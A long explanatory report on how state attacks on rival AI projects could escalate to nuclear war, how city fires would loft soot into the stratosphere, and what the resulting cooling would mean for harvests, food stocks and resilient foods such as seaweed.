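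Iran is the closest parallel to the MAIM ladder. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Assassins then killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire came after 12 days. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's actions against Iran. Five months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and started a much larger war.

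That war had other causes too, and the sabotage may have delayed it by years. But the attackers climbed nearly every step of the ladder without reaching a stable arrangement. They also chose when to start and stop their attacks with little fear of nuclear retaliation, which neither Washington nor Beijing could do against the other.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China appears to have adopted MAIM as policy or promised not to attack the other's AI projects. Earlier in 2026, Mazarr found that neither government seemed to be considering a preventive attack. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model.

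The idea has nevertheless moved closer to official debate. In September, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report called *Superpowers and AGI*. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the report urges the US government to prepare for extreme measures, up to military strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, the French site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The headline of *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 中华网, included the words "reckless in the extreme". This was the portal's reaction, not the Chinese government's, but it shows that such proposals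 are reported in China, where planners could take them as a sign of American intentions.

Attacks on data centres have become part of ordinary war. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that missile attacks on data centres were too far outside normal behaviour for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted that this norm would change, and to some extent it has. But the attackers were already at war and were hitting existing services, not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

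### From a damaged data centre to a nuclear exchange

The most likely attack on an AI project is sabotage that nobody can prove took place. A corrupted training run may look like a programming error, and a victim that suspects sabotage may still not know whom to blame. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter such attacks. These attacks are also the least likely to start a war, partly because an attack small enough to hide usually does limited damage.

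An open attack could lead to nuclear war through several further steps. The victim replies with force, the fighting grows into a major conventional war, and one side uses a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat or to save its arsenal. Suppose the chance of a military reply is 50%, the chance that the fighting then grows is 30%, and the chance that a major war turns nuclear is 20%. The chance that the original attack ends in nuclear use is

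0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3%.

If many cities burned in one in three of those wars, the figure would fall to 1%. If there were also a 5% chance over a decade that a government would order an open attack, the overall probability for that decade would be one in 2,000. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and they only illustrate how much each step matters.

The least likely steps are probably bombing a nuclear-armed rival's territory and escalating from conventional to nuclear war. A military reply to the bombing seems much more likely, since leaders who did not answer an open attack would invite another. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to the loss of the Yandex data centres, or to the Ukrainian drones that damaged some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. That is encouraging, but Ukraine could not threaten to disarm or permanently dominate Russia. A government that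 bombed an American or Chinese AI project would presumably believe its survival was at stake, so it might be slower to back down than in other crises.

The conflict could also skip stages of escalation. To reach data centres deep inside China, American forces might first have to destroy air defences and radars, and Chinese leaders could mistake this for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Warning systems can't detect whether a long-range missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A cyberattack on a power grid could accidentally cut off a military command post. In each case, whatever the attacker intended, the victim might think it had only minutes to save its ability to retaliate.

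Even if both sides used nuclear weapons, they might hit only remote data centres, ships or isolated bases and burn too few cities to threaten the world's food supply.

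## How burning cities could block sunlight

Most of the soot from a nuclear war would come from the fires that the explosions start, so P(soot | war), the second term in the argument for food preparedness, depends on what burns and how it burns.

### From the flash to the stratosphere

A nuclear fireball gives off intense heat for up to several seconds, which can ignite wood, paper and cloth kilometres away if nothing blocks it. The blast wave then knocks down buildings and breaks gas pipes and electrical equipment, which starts more fires. These secondary fires reportedly played a large part at Hiroshima, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned. But the blast can also blow fires out, and concrete rubble can bury the fuel.

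If enough fires burn at once, they may merge into a firestorm. Hot air rises in a central column and draws in wind from every side. This wind stops the fire from spreading outwards but helps it burn nearly everything inside. A firestorm is thought to need at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres a second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. Otherwise, the fires may form a conflagration, which moves with the wind and usually doesn't send smoke as high.

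These criteria are based on a few fires from the Second World War. In Hamburg, where the fuel load was about 156 kilograms per square metre, the firestorm of July 1943 sent smoke to an estimated height of 9–12 kilometres. Hiroshima had only about 39 kilograms per square metre, and that estimate became the minimum fuel load in the criteria. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the one at Hiroshima, perhaps because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.

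Soot, or black carbon, forms when fuel burns incompletely. It absorbs sunlight strongly, but smoke also contains organic particles that absorb much less. More intense fires tend to produce less but darker smoke per kilogram of fuel.

The heat of the fire carries the smoke upwards. Water vapour in the air releases more heat as it condenses, which can lift the plume several more kilometres. The same water can also form rain that washes out some of the rising soot. The National Academies call this removal a major unknown.

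Soot that reaches the upper troposphere, the layer where weather happens, can keep climbing after the fire has gone out because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. Simulations reproduced the ascent with smoke that was only about 2.5% black carbon.

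Most smoke particles leave the troposphere within about a week, but in the stratosphere they can only settle slowly. In still air at ground-level pressure, a particle a tenth of a micrometre across would fall about eight centimetres a day. Winds spread the soot around the world while a slow circulation carries air from the tropics towards the poles and back down. The particles typically last one to several years, and longer if sunlight has lifted them higher. Land cools quickly and oceans more slowly, so some of the cooling can outlast the soot. Rainfall also changes, and the heated stratosphere loses ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light through.

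How high soot rises matters at least as much as how much is released. Fires in the world's forests, grasslands and fields already release about 2–4 Tg of black carbon every year without causing anything like a nuclear winter, because most of it stays low in the atmosphere.

### Multiplying out the soot

Researchers who study wildfires estimate emissions by multiplying four quantities, and a fifth gives the amount that matters for nuclear winter:

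*S* = *A* × *F* × *b* × *k* × *h*

Here *S* is the soot that reaches the stratosphere, *A* the area burned, *F* the fuel per unit area, *b* the fraction of the fuel that burns, *k* the soot produced per unit of burned fuel, and *h* the fraction of that soot that reaches the stratosphere.

Suppose 100 weapons of about the size used on Hiroshima explode over cities. The table gives a low and a high value for each term, neither of them extreme.

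| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 325 km², if each fire resembles Nagasaki's | 1,300 km², if each resembles Hiroshima's |
| Fuel per square metre | 20 kg, near the average for US cities | 100 kg, for a dense city centre |
| Fraction burned | 50% | 100%, in a firestorm |
| Soot per kilogram of burned fuel | 8 g, from measurements of burning buildings | 20 g, an assumption common in nuclear winter studies |
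| Fraction reaching the stratosphere | 25%, about the Australian average | 75%, assumed for intense fires |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **0.0065 Tg** | **1.95 Tg** |

No term changes by more than a factor of five, but together they change the result by a factor of 300. One target can be near the high end on several terms at once, because a city with plenty of fuel is more likely to have a firestorm, which burns a larger share of the fuel and lifts the smoke higher. If the five terms varied independently, high and low values would partly cancel, and a typical range would be closer to a factor of 14.

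Even the low estimate may be too high, because the Australian figure is very uncertain. The National Academies derived it by comparing estimates of the smoke released at the ground with satellite estimates of the smoke in the stratosphere. The result was 28%, give or take 27 percentage points.

Fuel is also hard to measure. Nuclear winter researchers have often assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material per person and multiplied by population density. A study of Washington, DC, found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on each district's land use. Many city centres exceed the firestorm threshold, but averages for US cities range from 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, well below it. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Cold War study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, reports that some experts thought firestorms unlikely in American or Soviet cities for this reason.

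### What the climate models found

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the first full study of nuclear winter in 1983. Their one-dimensional model represented the atmosphere as a single column and left out much of the climate's response. Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock began publishing studies of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. Scouras, Ice and Proper trace this history in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), written for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

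The later studies used three-dimensional climate models. Robock's group also revisited the old scenario of a war between the United States and Russia, and Coupe and colleagues simulated it again in 2019 with a newer model.

| Study | War | Soot | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | About 70 Tg, mostly below the stratosphere | Land at about −20 °C after a month |
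| Robock, 2007 | India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | 1–2 °C on land, for years |
| Robock, late 2000s | US–Russian | 150 Tg | 7–8 °C for years, and still 4 °C after a decade |
| Mills, 2014 | India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | 1.1 °C in the first year, with a peak of 1.6 °C after five |
| Coupe, 2019 | US–Russian | 150 Tg | Similar to Robock's, and greatest after two to three years |

Studies of large wars start with a chosen amount of soot in the atmosphere, rather than individual fires, and calculate what happens next. They therefore show what 150 Tg of soot would do, but not how likely a war is to produce that much. The cooling also isn't proportional to the soot, because once the smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes less difference.

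If the global average temperature fell by 7–8 °C, the interiors of continents would cool by more than that, since land there would cool much more than the oceans.

### The Los Alamos study and its critics

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the same India–Pakistan war as Mills, using the same climate model. Mills had started with the soot already in the upper troposphere, but Reisner's team also simulated the fires. Most of the simulated smoke stayed too low to remain in the atmosphere for long. Temperatures differed slightly from normal for a few years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

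The disagreement is not mainly about how much soot the fires would make. Reisner's largest estimate was 3.69 Tg, not far below the 5 Tg that Mills used. To get a worst case, his team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. According to the National Academies, this equals 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram, whereas measurements for forests and buildings range from 0.5 to about 8 grams.

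The two teams disagreed much more about how much fuel burned. Wood is roughly half carbon, so 3.69 Tg of soot at Reisner's rate would require about 8 Tg of fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, producing 5 Tg would require 250 Tg of fuel, about 30 times as much. If that fuel were spread over 100 fires the size of Hiroshima's, each square metre would hold about 190 kilograms, more than the estimate for Hamburg. Under the rule of 11 tonnes of fuel per person, an area would hold this much if about 17,500 people lived in each square kilometre. The most crowded parts of Indian and Pakistani cities are denser than that, but many likely targets are not.

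A fire with a thirtieth of the fuel gives off far less heat, so its smoke rises less. Reisner's generous assumption about soot could not make up for this, because rain soon removes soot that stays low. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen focused on this problem in their 2019 reply, arguing that the simulated fire was unlike the mass fires a nuclear attack would cause in densely populated cities. Reisner's team published a response maintaining its position. Scouras and colleagues also attribute the dispute to disagreements about fuel and whether a firestorm would form.

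In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires, the smoke and the climate in separate models and combined the results, as the Los Alamos team had done. In their simulations, the smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in Reisner's, but the cooling ended sooner than in Mills's. Fires with plumes only two to four kilometres high had a negligible effect on climate, while more intense fires had a larger effect because they put more smoke into the upper troposphere.

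The Livermore work suggests that Reisner's result is plausible for a thinly built suburb and Mills's for a crowded centre with a firestorm, so neither should be applied to every target in a war. Mills's result may also be too severe because it assumes 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. If the fires made only 8 grams, his 5 Tg of soot would shrink to 2 Tg. However, the measurements come from ordinary building fires and experiments, and nobody has measured soot from a modern city in a firestorm.

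Independent researchers have done little to test either side's evidence. They can't easily obtain the code and data needed to repeat the Los Alamos fire simulations. The severe results come from a small group of scientists, and many later studies reuse the same few climate simulations.

### Two official reviews

The National Academies published their report in June 2025. The committee had access to classified information about the smoke that nuclear attacks might produce, but it ran no models of its own and did not say how much any particular war would cool the planet. It also left out radioactive fallout.

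According to the report, scientists can simulate fairly well how the climate would respond to a given amount of soot, but they know much less about targeting, fires and emissions. The committee thinks it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire, although many studies assume this. It criticises older scenarios with tens of thousands of warheads because arsenals have shrunk by about 90% since the Cold War. It expects a country to use around half of its weapons.

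Some of the committee's other points could change the results in either direction. Most studies treat smoke as pure black carbon, which climbs faster and higher in sunlight than real smoke would. Including organic particles would slow the ascent, but it would also add material to the smoke and might speed up ozone loss. The committee wants several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming, and to test each step across a range of assumptions.

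The United Nations is preparing a broader assessment, its first of this kind since 1988. In December 2024, the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and the economy, and it expects the panel's report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). It scheduled a session in Geneva for September.

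Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos is one of the UN panel's 21 members, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Dubey co-wrote the laboratory's 2019 response to Robock, so the panel will hear the sceptical case from someone who has argued it. The panel has seven working groups, whose research includes a review of existing papers, according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. But unless it can commission new fire simulations or surveys of fuel in cities, it will have to work with much the same evidence as the American committee.

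### Why the targets matter

Fuel differs so much from place to place that the number of warheads is a poor predictor of soot. The next table uses the formula to estimate how much soot one square kilometre of burning land produces, before any of it rises or rains out. The fuel loads and soot rates come from studies that the National Academies cite. For the suburb and the industrial district, the calculation assumes half the fuel burns.

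| What burns | Fuel per square metre | Soot per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Grassland | 0.5 kg | 0.2 tonnes |
| Temperate forest | 11.5 kg | 4 tonnes |
| US residential suburb | 13 kg | 50 tonnes |
| US industrial district | 44 kg | 170 tonnes |
| Dense city centre | 100 kg | 770 tonnes |

A burning city centre produces more than 3,000 times as much soot as the same area of burning grassland, and its smoke is more likely to reach the stratosphere.

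Missile silos are mostly in open country. The United States had 150 of them across about 16,000 square kilometres of North Dakota, according to NRDC (2001), an environmental group that modelled nuclear war plans. If that entire area were grassland and burned, it would release less than 0.004 Tg of soot. Attacks on silos would also raise dust, but the larger particles would fall within a day, and the total amount of dust would probably be small compared with the smoke from burning cities.

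An attack on nuclear forces could still burn cities. Many American bomber and submarine bases are close to cities, according to Atomic Archive. A strike on the submarine facility near Charleston, South Carolina, would have put more than 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects. Command centres, ports and arms factories can be in cities too.

The National Academies propose three wars of different sizes for future modelling, in which most warheads hit military targets outside urban areas:

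| Scenario | Warheads | In or beside urban areas | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, based on US and Russian arsenals | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Moderate, based on a US–Chinese war | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| Regional, based on India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 13% |

Mills and Reisner both assumed about 100 explosions in cities, five times as many as in the regional scenario. With 20 urban fires instead of 100, the high estimate in the worked case would fall from 1.95 Tg to about 0.4 Tg. The large scenario has 400 urban warheads with yields of 100 or 500 kilotons, roughly 7 to 33 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and each could ignite a much larger area. A war aimed mainly at military targets could therefore still burn hundreds of places where many people live.

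Isolated data centres, which a state might bomb to stop a rival's AI project, resemble silos more than cities. Nobody seems to have published fuel loads for them, so the figures here are a generous guess. Suppose a nuclear strike burns 12 square kilometres of grassland and a one-square-kilometre data centre campus that has as much fuel as an industrial district, plus 10,000 tonnes of diesel for backup generators. Oil burned after the Deepwater Horizon spill released up to 53 grams of soot per kilogram. At that rate, the diesel would produce most of the strike's roughly 700 tonnes of soot. It would take about 7,000 such strikes to produce 5 Tg, even if all the soot reached the stratosphere. A conventional attack would burn less. Data centres in built-up areas, such as the suburbs of northern Virginia, are not comparable to silos, because the surrounding buildings could burn as well.

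How a war starts therefore affects whether it can darken the sky. An exchange confined to AI facilities would not do so. An attack meant to disarm a rival would aim at silos, mobile launchers and bases, and the amount of soot would depend on how many of these were near cities. After a false alarm that seemed to show an all-out attack, leaders might order a large retaliation against a wider list of targets. Whatever the first targets are, the total soot also depends on where the victim strikes back. A country that has lost its silos but still has missiles at sea has little reason to fire them at its enemy's empty silos, and may aim at cities instead.

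## What lost sunlight does to harvests and food supply

The third question in the argument for food preparedness is whether soot in the stratosphere leads to famine. That depends on how much of the harvest survives and what people do with it.

Cold does the most damage to crops. In cool weather, they develop slowly, photosynthesise less and grow weaker roots. A variety bred to use the whole northern summer may still be unripe in autumn, and the longer it stays in the field, the more likely frost is to hit it. Dimmer light also gives plants less energy for growth, though haze scatters sunlight, and plants use scattered light more efficiently than direct sun. Less water also evaporates from a cooler surface, so less rain falls.

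In *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (2020), Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues separated these effects for a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They changed one feature of the weather at a time in five crop models and averaged the maize results over the first five years.

| Change in the weather | Loss of world maize output |
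|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 5.0% |
| Less sunlight | 3.7% |
| Less rain | 2.5% |
| Less heat radiated down from the sky | 0.9% |
| All four together | 12.1% |

At this level of soot, the losses from different causes add together. They probably wouldn't at 150 Tg, because drought can't reduce the yield of a crop that frost has already killed.

High latitudes lose the most because they cool more and their crops already have barely enough warmth. In the models, staple crop production fell by 20–50% north of 30°N, which includes most of the United States, Europe and China. Russian maize production fell by 48%. World rice production fell by only about 3%, since most rice grows nearer the equator, where some crops might benefit from cooler weather.

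In the simulation, the world lost an average of 11% of its calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans each year for five years. The worst year's loss, 12.4%, was 2.7 times the largest since records began in 1961. These figures exclude losses in India and Pakistan. If both countries lost their entire staple harvest, the five-year average loss would be 19%.

Ozone loss lets in more ultraviolet light, which does its harm later, as the sky clears. Jägermeyr and colleagues could not model its effect on crops. The effect on people seems minor. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the change in skin-cancer deaths after a 150 Tg war at about 17,000 over a century, before accounting for famine.

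### Where the figure of five billion deaths comes from

The same paper repeats the best-known estimate of nuclear famine, that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could lack food two years after a war. The estimate comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who ran three models in sequence. A climate model calculated temperature, rain and sunlight for six amounts of soot. A crop model used those results to calculate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model did the same for the ocean catch. Xia's team assumed that yields of all other crops would fall by the average of those four, and that livestock would shrink in line with their feed.

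Peak cooling over farmland ranged from 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. Crop calories fell by 7% over the first five years at 5 Tg and by up to 50% at 47 Tg. At 150 Tg they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and the climate took more than a decade to recover. Fish catches fell less, but they supply too few calories to make up for the lost grain.

The food available to people depended on how they used the crops. The next table compares two responses in the second year, by which time the study assumes stored food is gone. In one, farmers feed their animals as before, and in the other, half of the animals' grain goes to people. The last column uses the second response and assumes no food crosses borders.

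| Soot | Warheads on urban targets | Food calories, farming as usual | Food calories, half of feed to people | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | −8% | +14% | 0.26 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 | −24% | −6% | 0.93 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 | −33% | −17% | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | −42% | −28% | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | −49% | −37% | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | −81% | −77% | 5.34 billion |

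The three cases with 250 warheads differ in the size of the weapons. The population figures are for 2010, when the countries studied had about 6.7 billion people.

The deaths in the last column were calculated from each country's food supply rather than simulated. Xia's team took each country's food, gave 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it would support, and counted everyone else as starving. No real government would ration so ruthlessly, and spreading the food more evenly could leave more people with too little to survive.

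The ban on trade has a large effect in the small wars. By the same method, ending food trade in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, would have left about 5% of people unfed, or roughly 350 million. That is more than the 260 million in the 5 Tg case, where feed grain makes up for some of the lost imports. If food were shared equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone at 5 Tg even if farmers changed nothing, and at 47 Tg if people ate all the feed grain and wasted nothing at home.

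In the largest case, most people would starve even if countries shared food. A 77% cut leaves an average of about 650 kilocalories per person a day, enough to keep roughly a third of the population alive if food moved freely, compared with a fifth without trade. Eating all the food households now throw away would reduce the number of people without food only from 5.34 to 5.08 billion.

These figures assume very little adaptation. The study includes people eating some animal feed, using crops meant for biofuel, wasting less food and fishing more intensively. It leaves out switching to hardier crops or varieties, moving farming to warmer regions, clearing new farmland, building greenhouses and rationing stored food into the second year. It also leaves out seaweed, mushrooms, single-cell protein and sugar made from wood. Xia's team accepted that such foods could save lives but thought it would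 be hard to make all the changes in time for the second year. The figure of five billion therefore assumes that the world mostly carries on as before and that international food trade stops.

Other omissions make the study too optimistic. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, ultraviolet damage and shortages of irrigation water, and the study ignores the loss of fuel and fertiliser. At 5 Tg, the study's crop losses are smaller than the average of the six models that Jägermeyr and colleagues used. Each case above 5 Tg rests on a single run of one climate model.

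The biggest uncertainty is how much soot a war would produce. In the 150 Tg case, 4,400 warheads hit urban targets, 11 times as many as the National Academies placed in or beside urban areas in their largest scenario.

### Newer models and the first experiment

Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Penn State University, have since tested the crop losses with a different model. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, they simulated maize with Cycles, a farm model they extended to include damage from ultraviolet light. According to PreventionWeb, they covered 38,572 locations and six amounts of soot. Annual output fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover.

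Ultraviolet damage would peak six to eight years after the war and could cut annual output by a further 7%. The worst of the cold would be over by then, so the damage would mainly slow the recovery.

Shi and colleagues also modeled farmers switching to faster-ripening maize as temperatures fell and back to slower varieties as they rose. This increased production by 10% over the recovery period. But when the harvest is a fifth of its normal size, a 10% increase raises it only to 22% of normal. The right seed may also be scarce, so the team proposes preparing kits of seeds and instructions for each region in advance.

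The result broadly supports Xia's but isn't wholly independent, because Xia and Charles Bardeen, who ran the climate simulations for the 2022 study, also worked on this one. The agreement is stronger evidence for the crop modelling than for the projected climate after a war.

No one had ever checked a crop model against plants grown in nuclear winter conditions. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, made a start by growing wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. One chamber represented a tropical site, at 18–20 °C. It received 200 micromoles per square metre per second of light in the wavelengths plants use, about a tenth of bright midday sun. Another represented a temperate site, with 60 to 360 micromoles, and a control chamber had more light.

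In the tropical chamber, wheat yielded 2.1–2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. That came from six pots, three of them short of water. Canola and potatoes seemed to do about as well as on ordinary farms, but each result came from a single pot.

In the dim temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers still recovered 0.6–2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would gather much less from plants lying flat. The wheat in the brighter control chamber stayed upright, which suggests that low light caused the collapse. Canola stayed upright and yielded about the same in both chambers. Crop models don't include this kind of collapse, so they may overestimate how much grain temperate countries could harvest.

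A chamber is good for this sort of discovery because researchers can change the light while holding other conditions steady, but it's a poor guide to farm yields. Plants in pots don't face storms, pests, sudden frosts or growers new to canola, and a handful of pots is too few to show how much yields vary. Wind and rain would probably flatten weak wheat sooner than it fell over in the chamber's still air. The tropical result is encouraging because it shows that staple crops can ripen in such weak light if they are warm enough, but it doesn't establish that a tropical country could count on 60% of a normal wheat yield.

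### How long the stores would last

Stored grain determines how soon a bad harvest becomes a famine. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expects world cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season to equal 32.4% of a year's use (*World Food Situation*, 2026), which would last about four months at the present rate.

Much of the grain used today doesn't feed people directly, however. FAO forecast that people would eat 15% of the coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops) used in 2025/26 and animals 59%, with the rest going to uses such as ethanol. If people ate all of the stored cereals, at about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the stores would feed the world's 8.3 billion people for roughly six months. García Martínez and colleagues also estimate that world food stocks would last six months. Stocks would be larger if the war came just after the northern harvest. But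 some of the grain is in places that make it hard to distribute, including wheat that has piled up in Russia and Ukraine because of disrupted exports.

Even a small nuclear war could exhaust grain reserves if people and animals kept eating as usual. Jägermeyr and colleagues simulated maize and wheat reserves after a 5 Tg war, starting from 2006–08 levels. Reserves fell from 2.4 months of use to 1.3 months after the first year and to almost nothing by the fourth, when consumption had to fall by 13%. By then, 3.9 billion people lived in countries that had lost more than a tenth of their usual maize and wheat.

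### The gap in a severe nuclear winter

A rough budget shows how much food would be missing at 150 Tg. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day. In 2010, plants supplied about 2,340 kilocalories of food per person per day, including what households threw away. García Martínez and colleagues report that 36% of crop calories go to animals and 9% to biofuel and other uses, which leaves 55% for people. Total crop output is therefore about 2,340 ÷ 0.55, or 4,250 kilocalories per person per day, about twice what a person needs.

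Most of the calories fed to livestock never reach people. Even chickens need about eight calories of feed for each calorie of food they provide, and cattle need more than 30. In the budget below, all surviving crops therefore go to people. Six months of stored food is spread over three years.

| | Kilocalories per person per day | Share of need |
|---|---|---|
| Human need | 2,100 | 100% |
| Normal crop output | 4,250 | 202% |
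| of which food | 2,340 | 111% |
| of which animal feed | 1,530 | 73% |
| of which fuel and other uses | 380 | 18% |
| Crop output after a 90% loss | 425 | 20% |
| Stored food, over three years | 350 | 17% |
| **Gap** | **1,325** | **63%** |

The missing food would feed about 5.2 billion people. It equals 1.1 billion tonnes of grain a year, more than a third of the current cereal harvest, and resilient foods would have to supply most of it. If a tenth of the available food were wasted, the gap would grow to two-thirds of what people need. Xia's team assumed that the war itself would kill 360 million people, about 4% of today's population, which would shrink the gap slightly.

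García Martínez and colleagues cite a more hopeful estimate for a severe winter. Without adaptation, the world would have 15% of the calories it needs. That would rise to 51% if governments quickly redirected feed and biofuel crops to people, rationed food, managed stocks well and cut waste. The estimate may be higher partly because it counts milk, meat and fish, which the budget above omits.

The size of the gap is very sensitive to the crop loss. If *L* is the share of crops lost and *s* the share of need that stores can cover each year, the gap as a share of need is

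1 − 2.02 × (1 − *L*) − *s*.

With *s* at 17%, a crop loss of 80%, the figure Shi and colleagues found for maize, leaves a gap of 43% instead of 63%. At a loss of 50%, roughly Xia's 47 Tg case, the surviving crops would be just enough to feed everyone without using the stores. Hundreds of millions of people could still starve after such a war, but only because the grain was fed to animals, made into fuel or never reached them.

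## Seaweed, relocated crops and greenhouses

Some sunlight would still get through even after a 150 Tg war. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, models the tropics in the worst year with about 60% less of the light that plants use, daytime highs 14 °C lower and 68% less rain. Tropical farmers could still grow seaweed, plant crops that tolerate cold or cover their fields with plastic. People already do these things, but nobody has expanded them nearly as fast as a nuclear winter would require. Almost all the estimates of how much food these methods could supply come from ALLFED and its collaborators.

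### Growing seaweed on ropes

A seaweed farm consists mostly of ropes held in place by buoys and anchors. Farmers tie living fragments to the ropes, let them grow near the surface and cut them when they are large enough. They tie some of the harvest to new ropes, so a farm can expand from a small stock. Seaweed needs no soil or fresh water and tolerates weak light. The sea also cools more slowly than the land.

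If seaweed grows by a share *r* each day and always has room to spread, a stock *M*₀ grows in *t* days to

*M*₀ × (1 + *r*)^*t*,

and doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) days. ALLFED's *Growing Seaweed to Feed the World During Disasters* gives growth of up to 15% a day in the best waters after a disaster. The table shows how long 1,000 tonnes of wet seaweed would take to become 100 million tonnes, which could stock about 8 million hectares of farms.

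| Daily growth | Doubling time | From 1,000 tonnes to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 days | 236 days |
| 10% | 7 days | 121 days |
| 15% | 5 days | 82 days |

Starting with less seaweed causes a surprisingly short delay. A country with one tonne instead of 1,000 would need ten more doublings, or 50 days at the fastest rate. This matters for Africa because some of the best sites in a nuclear winter would be off Nigeria and Angola. Africa produced only 0.4% of the world's seaweed in 2019, while Asia produced 97%, according to *Nutrient Composition, Physicobiochemical Analyses, Oxidative Stability and Antinutritional Assessment*.

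Farmed seaweed grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because the plants shade one another. Hinge, Grilo and colleagues assume in *Seaweed cultivation* (2025) that farmers stock each hectare with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed and harvest when it reaches 36. By then, shading has cut growth to about a fifth of its uncrowded rate. Crowding therefore lengthens the time seaweed takes to triple from 8 days to 29 at an uncrowded growth rate of 15% a day, and from 23 days to 96 at 5%. A hectare yields about 33 tonnes of dry seaweed a year at the faster rate and 10 at the slower one.

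The growth rates come from a 2024 study by Jehn and colleagues, who combined the simulated climate after a 150 Tg war with a growth model for the red seaweed *Gracilaria tikvahiae*. They found that it would still grow well in much of the tropical ocean. Growth increased with the severity of the war, according to *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, a summary by UP MSI, the marine institute of one co-author. This is probably because cooling the surface lets nutrient-rich water rise from below.

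Jehn's team calculated that seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand after about nine months, as Diega reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Their scenario allows growth of 30% a day under ideal conditions, but modelled growth was mostly 5–15% a day even in the best quarter of the sites that Hinge and colleagues examined. As of 2025, Jehn's was also the only published study of seaweed growth in a nuclear winter. Farmers and tank experiments have shown how fast the seaweed *Gracilaria* grows today, but nobody has grown it at sea under nuclear winter conditions.

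Seaweed farms would probably run short of rope before they ran short of seaweed. Rivers and colleagues assume that the world could build 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, which would take 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day. They estimate that rope production in 2016 was about 224 tonnes a day. At that rate, 80,000 square kilometres of farms would take more than 30 years to build, compared with about 40 days if rope production rose 300-fold. The world makes enough plastic for this, but factories would need far more machines to spin and twist it into rope.

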